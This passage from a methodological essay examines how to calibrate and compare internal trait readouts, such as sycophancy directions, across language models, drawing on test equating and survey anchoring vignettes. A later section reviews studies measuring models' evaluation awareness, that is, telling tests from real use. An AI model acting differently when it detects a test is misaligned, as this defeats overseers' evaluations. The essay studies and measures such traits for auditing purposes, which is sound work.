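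The design reserves 6,554 exclusive features for each model in advance, and would do so even for a model and its rotated copy, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different two models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features they found did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. Some also depended on the training run. The feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all five runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's sovereignty, in only two or three.

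### When a trait has no counterpart

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to one model is a representation the other model lacks, though the other model may still have the concept. Llama can presumably write about Communist Party positions even if it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

Sycophancy could differ between A and B in the same way. Suppose that in A, praising users and giving in to them always go together, along one direction. In B they are separate, with praise along (1, 0) and giving in along (0, 1), and A's direction maps to (0.7, 0.7). A response from B that scores 4 on praise and 0 on giving in has a reading of 2.8 along the mapped direction, and so does a response with those scores reversed. An auditor who sees only the 2.8 can't tell whether B praised the user or gave in, and neither response has an equivalent in A.

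This is a failure of configural invariance, the most basic requirement for comparing two groups, and adjusting the unit or the zero point can't fix it. The auditor could instead compare the models separately on praise and on giving in, if each has a direction in both models that passes its controls.

Sometimes even that will fail, and model B will have no usable direction for the trait. B's score is then missing rather than zero, which is easy to overlook because the projection formula returns a number for any direction, even a random one. B may still flatter people as often as model A does, and the auditor can check this only by comparing what the two models write.

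## Calibrating readouts against shared behavioral anchors

An auditor needs known trait levels to put readings from models A and B on a common scale. These levels have to come from behavioral anchors, which are behaviors scored the same way in every model. Exam boards and survey researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, and their methods show how anchors work and when they give misleading results.

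### Exams with questions in common

A college admissions test uses different questions on different dates, and some versions are harder than others. Test developers use a process called equating to adjust the scores so that a student would get the same result on any version. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example with two versions of a 100-question test. One group of students averages 72 on the first version, and another averages 77 on the second. The second group may be better students, or they may have had an easier test.

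Twenty questions appear in both versions. On these, the first group answers 65% correctly and the second group 75%. The second group leads by 10 percentage points on these questions but by only 5 on the whole test, which suggests its version was about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning greatly simplifies the real statistical methods.

Common questions can also mislead if they don't represent the whole test. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of question. One group answers 70% of the first type and 80% of the second correctly, and the other group does the reverse, so both average 75%. If three quarters of the common questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and the second group looks better. Kolen advises making the common questions a "mini version" of the whole test. Sycophancy anchors that consist mostly of excessive praise would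 have the same flaw if model A tends to praise weak work and model B tends to give in when a user disagrees.

### People who use a scale differently

Survey questions about opinions have no correct answers, so researchers need another kind of anchor. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answer options ranged from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair.

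The survey also described five people who lacked clean drinking water, and respondents rated how much say each of them had. King and colleagues call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. In one, a woman and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win. In another, a man cannot vote and suffers in silence. Each person's amount of say is the same no matter who rates it, so differences between respondents' ratings of the same person show how they use the scale.

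King and colleagues replaced each respondent's rating of their own say with its position among that respondent's vignette ratings. This reversed the order of the two countries. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of the man who suffers in silence.

If ratings were continuous and free of error, two vignettes would be enough. Let y be a respondent's own rating and z₁ and z₂ the same respondent's ratings of the two vignettes. If the vignettes represent levels of 0 and 1, the respondent's level is

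(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

A respondent who rates the two vignettes at 2 and 4 and their own say at 3 has a level of 0.5, as does one who rates the vignettes at 3 and 5 and their own say at 4, because both rate their own say halfway between the vignettes.

The method assumes that all respondents understand a vignette in the same way on average (vignette equivalence) and that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for their own situation as for the people in the vignettes (response consistency). Response consistency would fail if, for example, respondents set a higher bar for "a lot of say" when rating themselves.

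*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a case in which researchers could check the vignette correction against an eye chart. Slovak respondents rated their eyesight lower than Chinese respondents did but scored substantially better on the chart. The corrected ratings put the two groups in the same order as the chart.

### The same assumptions for language models

Passages of text can serve as vignettes for models. Suppose people rate one passage 20 out of 100 for sycophancy and another 80. Two models process both passages, and the auditor measures each model's activations along that model's own sycophancy direction.

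| Model | Reading for the passage rated 20 | Reading for the passage rated 80 | Average reading for default responses | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

B's raw reading is five times A's, but B's default responses lie a quarter of the way from its lower anchor to its upper anchor, while A's lie halfway.

Vignette equivalence requires each passage to represent the same level of sycophancy in both models. It would fail if A represented "What a brilliant plan" as flattery and B represented it as ordinary politeness. Response consistency requires a reading to depend on sycophancy in the same way whether the model is processing someone else's text or writing its own. This may not hold, because Jeong found that emotion directions extracted from the two kinds of text were arranged quite differently within the same model.

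The correction can still help if response consistency holds only roughly. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, it only has to leave less bias than there was originally. Raw projections can differ tenfold between models that behave identically, so even mediocre anchors could improve the comparison.

The auditor could instead use each model's own behavior as the anchor. The self-anchoring scale, an older survey method, asks respondents to name the most extreme examples they can think of and place themselves between those extremes. King and colleagues object that this doesn't make respondents comparable if they know of different extremes. The position formula in the Assistant Axis study has the same weakness. The auditor can fix this by having a judge score how extreme each model's own examples are.

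### Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation

Ma and colleagues do this in a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). For each model and trait, it has five steps:

1. The model answers a set of open questions under three prompts: one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one.
2. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the first two sets of responses from 0 to 100. The averages are s(pos) and s(neg). The judge never scores the neutral responses.
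3. The researcher averages the activations over each set of responses and calculates how far the neutral average lies along the line from mean(−) to mean(+), where v is the trait direction:

   c = ((mean(neutral) − mean(−)) · v) / (v · v)

4. If c is below 0 it becomes 0, and if it is above 1 it becomes 1. This is called clipping.
5. The score is s(neg) + c × (s(pos) − s(neg)).

The formula for c has the same form as the one for vignettes, but the two poles are different responses in each model, and the judge's scores say what levels they represent. For example:

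| Model | s(neg) | s(pos) | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 0.4 | 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 |

B still scores 30 when its prompt discourages the trait, so it reaches the same score as A at a c of 0.4. An auditor who compared only the values of c would wrongly conclude that A has more of the trait.

Like the position formula, c cancels out any change of unit or zero point. Whether the resulting scores are correct depends on the judge and on how the trait varies between the poles.

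### Stable scores and accurate scores

Ma and colleagues applied PVNI to the Big Five traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They repeated each measurement with ten sets of prompts, varying the questions in one experiment and the wording of the trait instructions in another. For comparison, they ran two questionnaires and had the judge score open-ended responses directly.

PVNI's scores had the lowest standard deviation across prompt sets for every model and trait, but the size of the improvement varied. Across different questions, the standard deviation of Qwen's extraversion score was 15.3 when judged directly and 2.5 when interpolated. For Qwen's agreeableness score, the figures were 0.69 and 0.68.

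Stability alone says little about accuracy, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. An auditor needs scores that vary little between prompts compared with how much they vary between models. The interpolated scores also varied less between models, as the results for different questions show:

| Trait | Gap between highest and lowest model, judged | Same gap, interpolated | Average standard deviation, judged | Average standard deviation, interpolated |
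|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 21.0 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 21.8 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Neuroticism | 16.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

For neuroticism, the gap between models was 4.6 times the average standard deviation with judged scores and 4.0 times with PVNI's interpolated scores, so PVNI was no better at telling the models apart. For the other four traits, PVNI separated the models better by a factor of 1.5 to 4.2. That is an advantage, but a consistent difference can still be wrong, and the two methods ranked the three models in opposite orders on extraversion.

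### What the interpolation takes for granted

PVNI's scale comes from the judge's scores. If the judge scores Llama's chatty text 10 points higher for extraversion than equally outgoing text from Qwen, Llama's two poles and its final score all rise by 10 points. Ma and colleagues point out that the judge scores only the poles, while c comes from the model's activations. But c is a fraction of the distance between the poles, so the judge's scores are needed to convert it into an amount of the trait.

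The choice of judge may not matter much. *PERSONA* (2026) had models from three organizations score the same steered responses. Their scores for inventiveness were about 40 to 43 at a steering strength of −1 and 95 to 97 at a strength of 2. Judges trained on similar data could still share a bias, so comparisons with people are more informative. In the study of fictional characters, Geng and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of responses, close to the 76% agreement among the annotators. They still consider a judge's exact scores unreliable and used them only as a coarse filter.

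PVNI also assumes that default responses lie close to the line between the poles. Suppose in two dimensions mean(−) is (0, 0), mean(+) is (10, 0) and the neutral average is (4, 12). Then c is 0.4, although the neutral average is 12 units from the line and the poles are only 10 units apart. This could happen if the model's ordinary style differs from its style whenever it plays a role. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Reporting the distance from the line alongside c would at least show how serious it is.

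Clipping makes a model that lies beyond a pole look as if it lies at the pole. For example, safety training might make a model more agreeable by default than it is when prompted to play an agreeable character. If the poles are 20 and 90 and c is 1.2, the model scores 104 without clipping and 90 with it. A second model with the same poles and a c of 1.6 would also be clipped to 90. Clipping can also make scores look more stable, because c no longer varies between prompts once it reaches the limit.

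Finally, the trait has to increase in a straight line between the poles. Steering experiments give mixed evidence on this:

- In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line fitted the effect of steering well for all five moral foundations in Llama-3.1-8B.
- In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait scores peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then fell.
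- *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three different patterns among five traits in one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily and then collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse and high strengths produced a new, stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the usual behavior.

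Strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range, so the relationship may be smoother between the poles than these results suggest. But the third study found that the pattern didn't depend on how well a probe predicted the trait from activations, so an accurate readout doesn't guarantee a linear relationship.

### Llama's two neuroticism scores

With different questions, Llama's neuroticism score was 12.1 when the judge scored open-ended responses and 32.1 when interpolated, both on the judge's scale from 0 to 100. The 12.1 is an average of the judge's scores, while the 32.1 is an estimate of the score the judge would have given to neutral responses, which it never received.

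Ma and colleagues describe the two methods as sharing the same prompt format, so it isn't entirely clear which instructions Llama followed when it wrote the judged responses. A score of only 12 suggests the prompt did not ask for neuroticism. If these were default responses, the two numbers should be about the same.

A difference of 20 points is too large to be noise, given standard deviations of 3.1 and 1.1. The interpolated score was also higher in the other two models, by 8 points in Qwen and 20 in Mistral.

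One possible reason is that neuroticism doesn't rise linearly with c. Suppose Llama's poles score 5 and 90. A c of 0.32 then gives an interpolated score of 32, whereas a score of 12 would require a c of about 0.08. If Llama's text stays calm until its activations are well past a third of the way to the neurotic pole, the judge would rate it as barely neurotic at a c of 0.32.

Another possible reason is that v includes more than neuroticism. An anxious character probably hedges and warns more than a calm one, and an ordinary assistant also adds caveats. That shared habit could move the neutral average toward the neurotic pole.

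The poles could also be responsible. A clipped score can't be lower than s(neg), so if Llama still scored about 30 when told to be calm, its interpolated score would be at least that high. The published tables give neither the scores of the poles nor c, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

For an auditor who wants to know how neurotic Llama's text is, the judge's score of 12 is better than the interpolated score of 32, which is only an estimate of the judge's score. The 32 might reflect a tendency that doesn't appear in the text. To support that claim, a researcher would need separate evidence, such as a test showing that the interpolated score predicts Llama's behavior under pressure better than the judge's score does.

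### Steering curves

Calibration with more than two anchors can handle a relationship that isn't a straight line. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such relationships for steering in *Persona Dosing*. For each model, they trained a small network that takes a description of a trait and shifts the model's activations accordingly, instead of adding a fixed direction. They call the network's strength setting "flow time".

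For each trait, a judge scored responses at 13 strengths, and a curve that could level off but never fall was fitted to the scores. To request an average sycophancy score of 40, a researcher looks up the strength at which the curve reaches 40. That strength was 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.11 in Qwen3-8B and 0.30 in Gemma-3-4B.

Jin and colleagues then tested the curves on new questions. When they targeted sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 in Qwen, the average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. These errors cover only the targets that the curves could reach, which were 22 of 28 in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. Optimism had only one reachable target in each model. This kind of anchor is particularly hard to use for traits that a model already expresses strongly, because steering can hardly raise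 them, as Zeng and colleagues also found.

A curve can also go out of date. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen's steering network further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, although Qwen itself had not changed. They recommend remeasuring the curve after every update.

Ordinary steering with a fixed direction also needs a separate curve of effect against strength for each model. Pinto (2026) found in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that steering toward refusal reached half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in Llama and about 2,320 in Gemma.

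These curves relate behavior to steering strength, but an auditor needs to relate behavior to readings. Reading the activations during steering doesn't work with a fixed direction, because adding a multiple of v raises the projection at that layer by exactly the length of the added vector, even if the text doesn't change. A better approach is to save the steered responses that the judge scored about 20, 40, 60 and 80, run them through the unsteered model, and take readings there. This gives four calibration points for each model, although the model is again processing text it did not write in its normal state.

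### Passages that people have rated

Human ratings would remove the dependence on a judge model. Geng and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran quotations from 256 fictional characters through Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and compared each character's readings on 385 traits with volunteers' ratings. The correlation was positive for 95% of the characters, with a median of 0.33.

The failures came mainly from characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. Aladdin's clever talk, for instance, read as studious and disciplined, but volunteers rated him a spontaneous goof-off. For calibration, people should therefore rate the passage rather than the character who speaks it.

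The correlation of 0.33 also compares different traits within one character. For example, a character whom people consider more brave than kind tends to have a higher reading for bravery than for kindness. Calibrating a sycophancy readout instead requires that passages rated more sycophantic have higher readings. An auditor would have to check this separately in A and B.

### Regressing behavior on the readout

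A simpler approach is to collect many responses, each with a reading and a judge's score, and fit a line that predicts the score from the reading. *Neural Transparency* used a regression of this kind, between the trait level specified in a system prompt and the projection, to choose the best layer. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) divided the projection by the length of v a second time, then tested how well the result predicted known trait levels. The second division puts the two poles exactly 1 apart in every model but leaves the zero point arbitrary.

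The regression line is

predicted score = mean score + r × (SD of scores / SD of readings) × (reading − mean reading)

where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between readings and scores. Suppose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 in both models, but r is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. A response with a reading two standard deviations above average has a predicted score of 86 in A and 70 in B. The readout is noisier in B, so B's most sycophantic responses look milder than A's.

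For this reason, Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, distinguishes prediction from equating. Predicting one score from another minimizes error, but the formula doesn't work in reverse and often depends on the group that supplied the data. Linear equating doesn't use r, so the example response would score 90 in both models. Equating is not necessarily better, because when r is low, much of a high reading is noise.

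Moses lists six requirements for equated scores to be interchangeable. The two tests should measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. It should not matter to test takers which one they take, the conversion should be the same in every subgroup, and it should work in both directions. Moses calls these requirements aspirational even for exams, and readouts from two language models will rarely meet all six, but they are a useful checklist.

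Regression also has a simpler limitation. The fitted line always passes through the average reading and the average score, so if the auditor fits it to a model's default responses, their average predicted score equals their average judged score. Comparing A's average predicted score with B's then gives the same result as comparing their average judged scores, which requires no readout.

### Choosing the anchors

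The best anchors are close to the behavior the auditor wants to measure. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spreading them evenly over the range of respondents' own answers. It gives the example of someone who can run 500 miles in a day, for whom a mobility rating would be uninformative. PVNI's poles are extreme by design. If the default responses of A and B score between 20 and 50 for sycophancy, anchors at about 15, 30, 45 and 60 would be more useful than a pair at 5 and 95.

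Each set of anchors should also vary in only one trait. If the sycophantic anchors are warmer than the candid ones, a warm model will seem sycophantic. Whoever writes the anchors may find that they need one set for praise and another for giving in.

The anchors should also be collected under the same conditions as the readouts. In Pinto's experiments, steering Gemma reached half its effect at a strength of about 2,320 in ordinary chat, but at 1,434 when the model worked as an agent with tools. Anchors from chat may therefore give the wrong scale for an agent, even when the model is the same.

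Kolen suggests linking two versions of a test twice, through separate sets of common questions, to check that the results are consistent. An auditor could likewise calibrate A and B once with workplace conversations and once with medical ones. If A comes out 15 points more sycophantic than B with the first set and 10 points less with the second, neither result is reliable. Keeping one behavior out of the calibration also helps, because the auditor can use it for a final check. For example, a program can count, without any judge, how often each model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

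### What a readout adds once behavior has been judged

PVNI needs a judge to score two of its three sets of responses. If the auditor has the judge score the neutral set as well, the amount of judging increases by half, and the added scores directly measure how strongly each model shows the trait.

The interpolated score is more stable for a given number of prompts, but averaging the judge's scores over more prompts also reduces their variation. If the ten prompt sets are independent, averaging over all of them divides the standard deviation by about 3.2. For Llama's neuroticism, the standard deviation would fall from 3.1 to about 1.0, compared with 1.1 for interpolation with a single set. The results for Llama's other traits would be similar. In Mistral, interpolation with one set would still be more stable than the ten-set average on all five traits.

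A calibrated readout is more useful where judging every response is impractical. Calculating a projection takes little computation, so a developer could monitor every conversation and send only a sample to the judge. Readings taken at the end of the prompt are also available before the model responds.

Large differences between the readout and the judge's score can also be informative. Suppose a response has a calibrated reading of 80 for sycophancy but a judged score of 20. The judge may have missed subtle flattery, the model may have represented flattery without producing it, or the calibration may be wrong for that kind of conversation. The auditor has to examine such cases to find out which explanation is right, but the readout narrows thousands of responses to a few worth reading.

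## Whether a ranking of models by internal readouts means anything

Suppose the auditor has readings from ten models instead of two and wants to publish a league table, with the model that reads highest for sycophancy at the top. The argument for such a table has four premises:

- Each model has a direction for sycophancy.
- The directions all concern the same trait.
- In each model, readings rise as behavior becomes more sycophantic.
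- All the readings share a unit and a zero point.

We can conclude that a model with a higher reading behaves more sycophantically only if readings rise with sycophancy in a straight line, or along the same curve, in every model. Suppose A's reading equals its sycophancy level, while B's equals its level squared and divided by 100. Both models read 0 at level 0 and 100 at level 100, so they seem to share a scale. But A reads 50 at level 50 and B reads 36 at level 60, so the table ranks A above B even though B is more sycophantic.

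When one of the premises fails, the league table fails too, but a weaker conclusion usually survives.

### When one model has no usable direction

The standard procedure found no direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, so an auditor who ranks models on malice has no reading for that model. The auditor should leave it out of the ranking rather than treat the missing reading as a low one, even though gpt-oss may well be the least malicious model in the table.

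Borrowing a direction from a fine-tuned variant would allow gpt-oss to be included in the table again, but its reading would come from a different procedure than the other models' readings. Even the standard procedure involves choices that don't suit all models equally. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss. They call the contrasts between their two models exploratory because the models differ in family, size and later training.

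### When the directions concern different traits

Two directions with the same label can represent different versions of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the "evil" responses from their checkpoints into four kinds described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who challenge one's self-image, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Cruelty for pleasure became more common early in training, but attacks to defend one's self-image and harm for an ideal stayed rare. They conclude that differences between the directions correspond to meaningfully different versions of the character.

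If model A's "evil" direction mostly reflects cruelty and model B's mostly reflects ruthlessness, ranking the two models on "evil" has no clear meaning. The auditor can still compare responses from the same model on whatever its direction tracks. If both models have separate directions for cruelty and ruthlessness, the auditor could also try to rank the models on each trait.

Questionnaire rankings also depend on how the traits are measured. Contreras tested 25 models for the same 12 tendencies using both direct self-descriptions and scenarios with four possible answers. The two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

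### When readings don't follow behavior

The closest published work to a ranking of models by internal readouts is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models from four families. They used 203 pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts to extract a direction in every layer of each model. They then projected 400 other prompts onto each direction and calculated the AUROC for telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance. The best layer's AUROC was further from 0.5 in larger models, and the researchers concluded that these models are more aware of being tested.

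In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Best layer's AUROC | Relative depth of that layer (1 = last) | Correct when asked |
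|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
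| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |

The rise in AUROC with model size disappeared. In Gemma, AUROC fell as the models grew, and in Qwen it rose, fell and partly recovered. Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis because of its anomalous results, which they linked to test questions in its training data. Manek found no sign that any of the 11 models had simply memorized the test.

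The AUROC is also weak evidence of which models answer correctly. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.26. It is 1 among the three Gemma models and −0.6 among the six Qwen models. None of these correlations is statistically significant, so the results don't support using the readout to rank behavior, but they don't show that it is misleading either. The behavioral test is also imperfect. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so its low score may reflect trouble following instructions.

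AUROC measures how cleanly a direction separates two kinds of text, not how much of a trait a model has. Although it has no unit, ranking models by AUROC only compares how easily the trait can be detected in each one. If model A's sycophancy direction has an AUROC of 0.95 and model B's has 0.80, flattery is easier to detect in A's activations, but B may still flatter people more often.

Even that conclusion needs context. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a score from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, means little without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score one could reach without the computation of interest, and the ceiling is the score one could reach with all the available information. A simple way to use them is

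normalized score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When scores are rescaled so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the floor was 0.5 and the ceiling 0.7, but about 0.89 if the floor was 0.2 and the ceiling 0.65. For a sycophancy readout, the floor might be the score of a classifier that only counts words such as "brilliant".

### When there is no common unit or zero point

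Without a common scale, the auditor can still compare responses, prompts or conversations within each model. Together, these comparisons can support a claim about all the models, such as that a certain system prompt raises the sycophancy reading in all ten.

Manek used this approach to check whether models had memorized test questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so it should be low for memorized text. On the test questions, perplexity was 146 for Gemma 2 2B and 26 for Qwen 2.5 32B, but these numbers aren't comparable because models from different families split text into different tokens. Manek therefore divided each model's perplexity on the test questions by its perplexity on similar questions. The ratio was 5.8 for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. It was above 1 for all 11 models, the opposite of what memorization would produce, and this conclusion doesn't depend on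 how the models rank.

### Effect sizes and behavior in four models

Syed's experiment with insecure code lets us compare a readout with behavior in four model families. For each model, Syed reports an effect size for how far fine-tuning shifted it along its own direction. There are also three counts of responses with unwanted code (code spillover): one from the original run, one from a second run on the same 115 prompts, and one from 12 new prompts.

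| Model | Effect size | Spillover, original run | Spillover, second run | Spillover, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 614 | 43 of 115 (37%) | 49 of 115 | 5 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96 | 76 of 115 (66%) | 70 of 115 | 9 of 12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 24 | 50 of 115 (43%) | 55 of 115 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 72 of 115 (63%) | 83 of 115 | 7 of 12 |
| Rank correlation with effect size | | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

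The rank correlation comes from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the original run, Gemma ranks first for effect size and last for spillover, a difference of 3. The other models' ranks differ by 1, 0 and 2. The squared differences add up to 14, so for four models Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 − 84/60, or −0.4. Generating the responses again moved Llama above Qwen and changed the correlation to −0.8.

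Syed never proposed a ranking, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failed one. All four directions separated fine-tuned from original activations with 99.6% accuracy, and Syed attributes the different effect sizes to how far the activations moved, not to how detectable the change was. The training also differed, because memory limits meant Gemma was trained on text half as long as the other models were.

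An effect size is usually the shift in a model's average reading divided by the standard deviation of its readings, so Gemma's 614 could reflect unusually uniform readings as well as a large shift.

### Qwen and Llama under four methods

Ma and colleagues scored the same models on the same traits in several ways, which allows a more direct check. The table shows scores for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B from two questionnaires, from a judge's ratings of their open-ended answers, and from the interpolated readout. Each figure is an average over ten sets of questions, followed by the standard deviation.

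| Trait | Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Interpolated readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Qwen | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| | Llama | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | Qwen | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| | Llama | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
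| Extraversion | Qwen | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| | Llama | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| | Llama | 77.5 ± 5.1 | 85.4 ± 2.2 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Neuroticism | Qwen | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| | Llama | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

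Neuroticism is the only trait on which all four methods rank the models in the same order, with Qwen higher. Agreement on one trait out of five is about what chance would produce. Four coin flips all match one time in eight, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of five traits shows full agreement. Qwen's lead in neuroticism on the 50-item questionnaire is only 2.5 points, which is far too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of 18 and 10. When Ma and colleagues' third model, Mistral-7B, is included, no trait keeps the same order under all four methods.

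Noise doesn't explain most of the disagreement between the judge and the interpolated readout. For extraversion, Qwen scores 19.5 points higher than Llama with the judge, but Llama scores 8.1 points higher on the readout. If the ten sets of questions are independent, the standard errors of these gaps are about 5.0 and 0.9 points, so both gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The same is true of conscientiousness, where Llama scores 7.2 points higher with the judge and Qwen scores 1.1 points higher on the readout.

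The orders are also stable. Ma and colleagues repeated all the measurements with reworded role-play instructions instead of new questions, and each of the 20 comparisons between Qwen and Llama came out in the same direction. An auditor who used only one method would see the same order every time and might take it for a fact about the models. Ma and colleagues mainly claim that interpolation reduces variation between prompts, not that its scores are correct in absolute terms regardless of the judge used.

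### Why a few models can't settle it

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. If a readout had nothing to do with behavior, it would still have a 1 in 24 (4.2%) chance of ranking all four correctly. A ranking with two neighbors swapped is no longer good evidence, because 4 of the 24 orders are at least that accurate. Syed's correlation of −0.4 is even weaker evidence, since 9 of the 24 orders give −0.4 or lower.

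Researchers also tend to try more than one readout. An auditor who tests ten independent combinations of layer and extraction method on four models has a 35% chance of finding at least one perfect ranking by luck. In practice, the combinations are not fully independent, so the chance would be lower, but nobody can calculate it unless the auditor reports how many they tried.

Ranking more models gives stronger evidence, but the evidence improves slowly. With five models, the probability of getting a perfect order by chance is 1 in 120. But few readouts will produce a perfect order, and measuring imperfect agreement takes many more models. Contreras compared human ratings of responses from 25 models with ratings from a panel of judge models. For responsiveness, the correlation was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.86, which includes both nearly useless and excellent agreement.

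### The best case for a ranking

Some rankings can still be meaningful. It is easier to rank models correctly than to score them accurately, because an error affects the ranking only if it is large enough to make two models change places. Suppose model A has a calibrated sycophancy score of 20 and model B has 70, and either score could be off by up to 15 points. B still ranks higher in the worst case, 55 to 35. If the scores were 48 and 55, the auditor couldn't tell which model was more sycophantic.

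The margin of error should cover the choice of method as well as variation between prompts. In the comparison of Qwen and Llama, switching from judged answers to interpolated readouts changed the gap between the models by only 0.4 points for agreeableness, but by 28 for extraversion. The switch would not have erased a 30-point lead on any of the five traits. This is a rough guide from two models, but it suggests auditors should be wary of leads of 5 or 10 points, even when the standard deviations are small.

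The argument is stronger for related checkpoints, because they share coordinates and the auditor can read both along the same direction. But dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations puts even a model and its successor in slightly different coordinates, so Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the older model's standard deviations.

Syed's study includes a comparison of this kind. Fine-tuning Qwen on insecure code produced an effect size of 96, while fine-tuning it on secure code with the same settings produced 0. A gap that large within one family is far more persuasive than the one between Gemma and Llama. However, an effect of exactly zero is odd because almost any fine-tuning changes activations a little, so it would be worth checking that the secure-code training changed the model at all.

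The strongest realistic ranking would cover checkpoints of one model, use scores calibrated on shared behavior, and treat models with similar scores as tied. A ranking of models from different families would depend more on calibration, so an experiment should test whether the calibration works.

### A test with graded models

A good test needs models whose sycophancy varies in known steps within several families. Recent work shows how to build them. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights, to strengthen or weaken each of the Big Five traits in six models from three families. The adapter's change ΔW is multiplied by a scale s and added to the original weights:

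W_new = W + s × ΔW

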